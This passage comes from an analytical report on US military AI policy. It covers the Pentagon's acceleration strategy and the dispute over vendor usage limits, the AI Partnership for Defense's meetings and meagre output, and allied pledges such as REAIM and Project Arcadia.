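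The department has a serious argument for the change, which is that commercial models improve within months and a military that takes years to approve one will fight with outdated software. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "speed defines victory in the AI era". On company restrictions, the administration appeals to democratic accountability. The White House describes a chain of command that runs from the public through the elected president to the soldier. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no outside party can disable or alter a military AI system without approval, a protection that a commander who depends on the system in battle has good reason to want.

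Critics answer that speed and responsibility don't conflict in the way Hegseth implied. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention ethical use. It also warned that commanders might now interpret the department's preference for "meaningful human control" in different ways, or ignore it. The directive uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the department had less to abandon than that criticism implies.

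The "any lawful use" clause also leaves the department's internal rules in place and removes only the seller's limits. But those rules are then the only restraint beyond the law itself, and no federal statute bans autonomous weapons. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight predicted tension with the safety guardrails and usage policies that AI companies commonly apply.

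That tension led to an open dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labeled the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner criticized Trump's order in Common Dreams as possibly political. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to Bot Mutiny.

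## What is the AI Partnership for Defense, and what has it done?

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum where defense officials from 16 countries compare their experiences of adopting AI. It met eleven times between September 2020 and June 2025. The meetings covered most of what a defense ministry should consider before it buys AI, but they are not publicly known to have produced any shared tool, dataset or system.

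Esper outlined work on ethics, data sharing, joint development and interoperability in his speech, and The Sociable reported that he expected the Partnership to add more countries within a year. New members joined within nine months, and two meetings dealt with ethics. There is little to show for the promises on data sharing, joint development and interoperability, which mattered more because keeping them would have changed what allied forces could do together.

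### The first meeting

The Partnership first met online on 15 and 16 September 2020. Besides the United States, JAIC (2020) lists delegations from Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to Breaking Defense, these countries had responded most eagerly when the JAIC approached them. Three of them (Finland, Israel and Sweden) had no mutual defense treaty with the United States at the time. About 100 officials took part, about 20 of them American. They spent the first day on ethical principles and military uses of AI, and the second on putting the principles into practice.

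The JAIC called the Partnership a "recurring forum" for discussing policies and problems, and hoped that frameworks for sharing data would follow. The Partnership is neither a treaty nor an alliance, so members have no duty to defend one another or to adopt any particular system. No public document gives it its own budget.

Officials disagreed in public about whom the forum was for. Esper had announced it in a speech about beating China and Russia, and Tucker (2020) wrote in *New Pentagon Initiative Aims to Help Allies, Contractors Work Together on AI* that its purpose was to compete better with those two countries. That January, Jack Shanahan, then the JAIC's director, had said he wanted NATO allies to help the United States gain an advantage over both rivals, and had complained that ethical debates had "immobilized" some allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD AI Leader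 Wants Closer Collaboration With NATO*.

After the first meeting, Mark Beall, the JAIC's head of strategy and policy, told Breaking Defense that the partnership was "not about countering anybody" and that he would welcome it if competitors adopted responsible AI too. His description was probably more acceptable to foreign governments than Esper's, since some would have hesitated to join a group aimed at China. But Beall also said that the group was rallying around human rights and "digital liberty", values on which Esper had just attacked China, and he did not expect China or Russia to join soon. By the following May, the JAIC was itself using Esper's language, writing about the advantage of alliances "in an era of great power competition".

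### Eleven meetings in five years

The JAIC aimed for three meetings a year and at first nearly met that goal. The second meeting, in January 2021, covered data readiness, meaning whether a military's data are good enough for AI to use. The third, on 26 and 27 May 2021, covered recruiting and training staff. According to the JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021), Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined that month, bringing the membership to 16.

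According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021), Britain hosted the fourth meeting on 20 and 21 October 2021 and was the first country outside the United States to host one. The theme was governance, meaning the policies, standards and risk rules under which a ministry uses AI. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, by then the JAIC's director, said in JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* that "there is not one size fits all". That is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the aim of getting 16 militaries to work as one. Canada hosted the fifth meeting, on how defense institutions can work with companies and universities, on 2 and 3 March 2022. Members worked through scenarios together, according to JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022).

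The partnership then met less often, holding its first five meetings over 18 months and the next six over more than three years. There seems to be no public announcement of the sixth or the eighth. The Pentagon and Norway's defense ministry ran the seventh on 7 and 8 June 2023, which returned to the subject of data and focused on its quality. The eighth was probably about command and control, because CDAO, which had absorbed the JAIC, did not list that among the forum's topics that summer but did the next April.

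The ninth meeting, on 10 and 11 April 2024, was about AI procurement and partnerships. CDAO (2024), an announcement dated 4 April, describes the discussions in the past tense, although they began six days later. Either the date is wrong or the office wrote its account in advance, so the announcement is weak evidence of what members discussed.

Members finally met in person for the tenth meeting, on 28 October 2024 in Reston, Virginia. They held panels and tabletop exercises on how to put Responsible AI into practice (CDAO, *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement*, 2024). The eleventh meeting, on 25 June 2025, was about use cases, with presentations on what had gone well and badly with autonomy and with turning prototypes into working systems. CDAO (2025) still counted 16 members.

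The announcement of that eleventh meeting was still the newest entry on CDAO's blog in December 2025, and no later meeting had been made public by early December 2026. The forum may well still exist, since the department said existing partnerships would continue when it announced the office's new name that November.

### What came out of it

Outsiders can't easily judge what members gained, because the meetings are private. CDAO said the confidential setting in Reston encouraged candid talk, which is plausible. If one ministry avoided a bad purchase because another admitted to a failure, that would be a real benefit, but the public would never hear about it. Official praise isn't much evidence of benefits either. In 2023 CDAO was still quoting the National Security Commission on AI's description of the Partnership as "a critical vehicle" for cooperation, which dated from early 2021, when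 the Partnership had barely started.

Privacy explains the missing frameworks and tools less well. Armed forces could disclose that a data-sharing agreement exists while keeping its contents secret. Beall said his personal goal was a framework for sharing data and working together on powerful algorithms, but no such framework is public. In September 2020, The Diplomat doubted that governments could discuss such technology in any depth without breaking their own export control laws or giving away a military advantage.

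Eleven of the Partnership's 16 members now belong to NATO, so data sharing within NATO is a rough measure of how far allies have come. In May 2026, NATO's 32 countries still shared commercial data through "exceptions and workarounds", according to an official quoted in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026). The Partnership isn't responsible for NATO's rules, but if it had produced a working data-sharing framework, its NATO members would have had an obvious use for it.

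Joint testing might have been an easier place to start. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, pointed out that the United States already had agreements with 11 countries that let each side pay to use the other's test facilities. All but Italy were in the Partnership. Joint testing would have needed no new treaty or shared budget. An AI system that works in one country's tests may fail in unfamiliar conditions, so testing it in several countries would show more about its reliability and might persuade allies to trust it. None of the announcements of the Partnership's meetings mentions a joint test.

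### Trabucco's objections, and how far the allies agreed

In the October 2020 article *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, Lena Trabucco, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, welcomed the Partnership as a step toward a more considered approach to military AI, but expected it to face three problems. She called the first "legal interoperability". Members have different legal duties and data rules, so one country's forces may be unable to share data that another's need. She thought this would matter most for the European members, seven of the 12 partners, because of the European Union's restrictions on data.

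She was partly wrong about the cause. EU data protection law has clear exceptions for defense, but some European countries choose to apply it to their armed forces anyway, as Stanley-Lockman explained in the study of allies' AI ethics. These governments can reverse that choice without EU approval, although the United States would have to persuade each one separately.

Trabucco's prediction has held up better than her explanation. In July 2026, the German Marshall Fund (2026) wrote that the United States uses AI across its operations, including for targeting, while European allies have generally been more restrained. It warned that allies will struggle to field systems that work together unless they share at least a basic standard for particular military uses. The EU still has no explicit rules on military AI, so the gap comes more from national policy than from the EU law that worried Trabucco.

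Her second objection was that important European states were missing, especially Germany and the Netherlands. She linked Germany's absence to a disagreement with France, which was eager to use military AI, while Germany preferred to talk about AI's economic and social benefits. Germany and the Netherlands both joined about seven months later, but this did not settle the disagreement. Italy, Poland and Spain have never appeared on the membership list.

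Stanley-Lockman's comparison of six allies ranked France and Australia first, followed by Britain and Canada, whose views were "emerging", and then Germany and the Netherlands, whose views were "nascent". The ranking is based on what each country had published, so it reflects openness as much as how developed each country's thinking was, since a ministry may have unpublished rules. German officials had concentrated on arms control and autonomous weapons, and left much of the thinking about design to industry. Airbus, for example, had set up an expert panel with a German research institute to examine the ethics of a planned Franco-German-Spanish combat aircraft.

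All six held that existing law applies to military AI, that people must stay responsible for decisions, and that engineers should look for ethical risks while designing a system. They had fewer differences, several of which came from civilian policy. Canada's defense department, for instance, had to follow the government's general procedure for assessing the impact of algorithms.

France and Australia also considered whether a country keeps control of technology it buys from abroad, a concern the American principles don't spell out. Stanley-Lockman warned that this concern could conflict with purchases that make allies dependent on the United States.

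Even modest differences between countries' rules can matter in a joint operation. If one country forbids its forces to use a system that its partners rely on, those forces may have to miss part of the mission, and the partners may feel they are facing more than their share of the danger. Stanley-Lockman described this as a future risk and gave no example of it having happened.

Trabucco's third objection, that the Partnership had no strategy beyond shared values, still holds. The agendas moved from ethics to data, staffing, governance, industry, data again and purchasing. This is a reasonable sequence of topics for a ministry that is new to AI, but it doesn't lead toward any stated goal. Trabucco acknowledged that a loose forum can adapt to unforeseen problems. But that looseness also means nobody can tell whether the Partnership is succeeding, because it has never published a target.

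### Pledges and summits

The United States had more success collecting signatures for a broader set of principles, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it unveiled in February 2023. That November, 45 countries joined it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China did not, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. Israel and Norway, both members of the Partnership, were not on the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published at the time, although Norway had co-hosted a Partnership meeting five months earlier.

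The Declaration contains ten measures. According to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, military AI should have well-defined uses, people should be able to audit it, and senior officials should review the applications with the most serious consequences. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's five principles. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that states endorsing the text make a political commitment to see that their armed forces adopt the measures.

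By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and they met in the United States to plan three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). That is more than three times the membership of the Partnership, but signing a pledge commits a government to much less than sharing data does.

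The Netherlands and South Korea, both members of the Partnership, started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document that binds nobody, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) traces how support for them rose and then fell:

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
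| The Hague, 2023 | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 within weeks | no | no |

The document from A Coruña, Spain, has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it on the day. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Dawn, 2026). An adviser to the process said others were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal obligation. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but each fears being the only one to accept them.

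The list had grown to 45 by July 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 13 of the Partnership's 15 members other than the United States, all except Estonia and Israel. Most of the countries that Esper had gathered behind American leadership on ethics therefore endorsed principles that the United States refused to endorse. The refusal came a month after Hegseth's January memorandum, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

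### Cooperation in 2026

The United States still wants to share military data with allies, but its most ambitious plan involves a much smaller group. In May 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), which have long shared intelligence, committed to a common platform called Project Arcadia. They want it to carry the data that AI and command systems depend on, and to give all five forces the same picture of a battlefield. The Department of War's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026) calls the commitment "binding" but gives no date by which the platform should work. The next summit was due in Sydney in November.

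If it works, Arcadia would deliver much of what Esper promised in 2020, but only for four members of the Partnership and New Zealand, which never joined. The choice makes sense because five countries that already trust one another with secrets are easier to connect than 16 with very different ties to Washington. It also leaves out Japan, South Korea and every EU member.

Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office and so inherited the Partnership, told a conference in Washington in September 2026 that allies in NATO and the Five Eyes "don't have the resources that we do" and lack American experience and scale. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) reports that he also said his office was helping them avoid some of the Pentagon's own mistakes, which is close to what the Partnership's meetings were for.

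Stanley is probably right about resources. The Pentagon has committed roughly $800 million to contracts with four American AI companies, and no European defense ministry has an AI budget of that size. Stanley-Lockman observed in 2021 that the capability gap was widening because allies spent less on digital technology. But money may matter less on the battlefield than he implied. Ukraine has far less money than any Five Eyes country except perhaps New Zealand, but it has got good results from cheap autonomous systems that it improves every few weeks.

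European governments are starting their largest defense spending programs since the Cold War and have to decide whether to buy established American systems or wait years for European ones. Buying American is the quickest way to interoperability, but it would also make them dependent on a foreign supplier, which France has counted among the ethical risks of military AI from the start.
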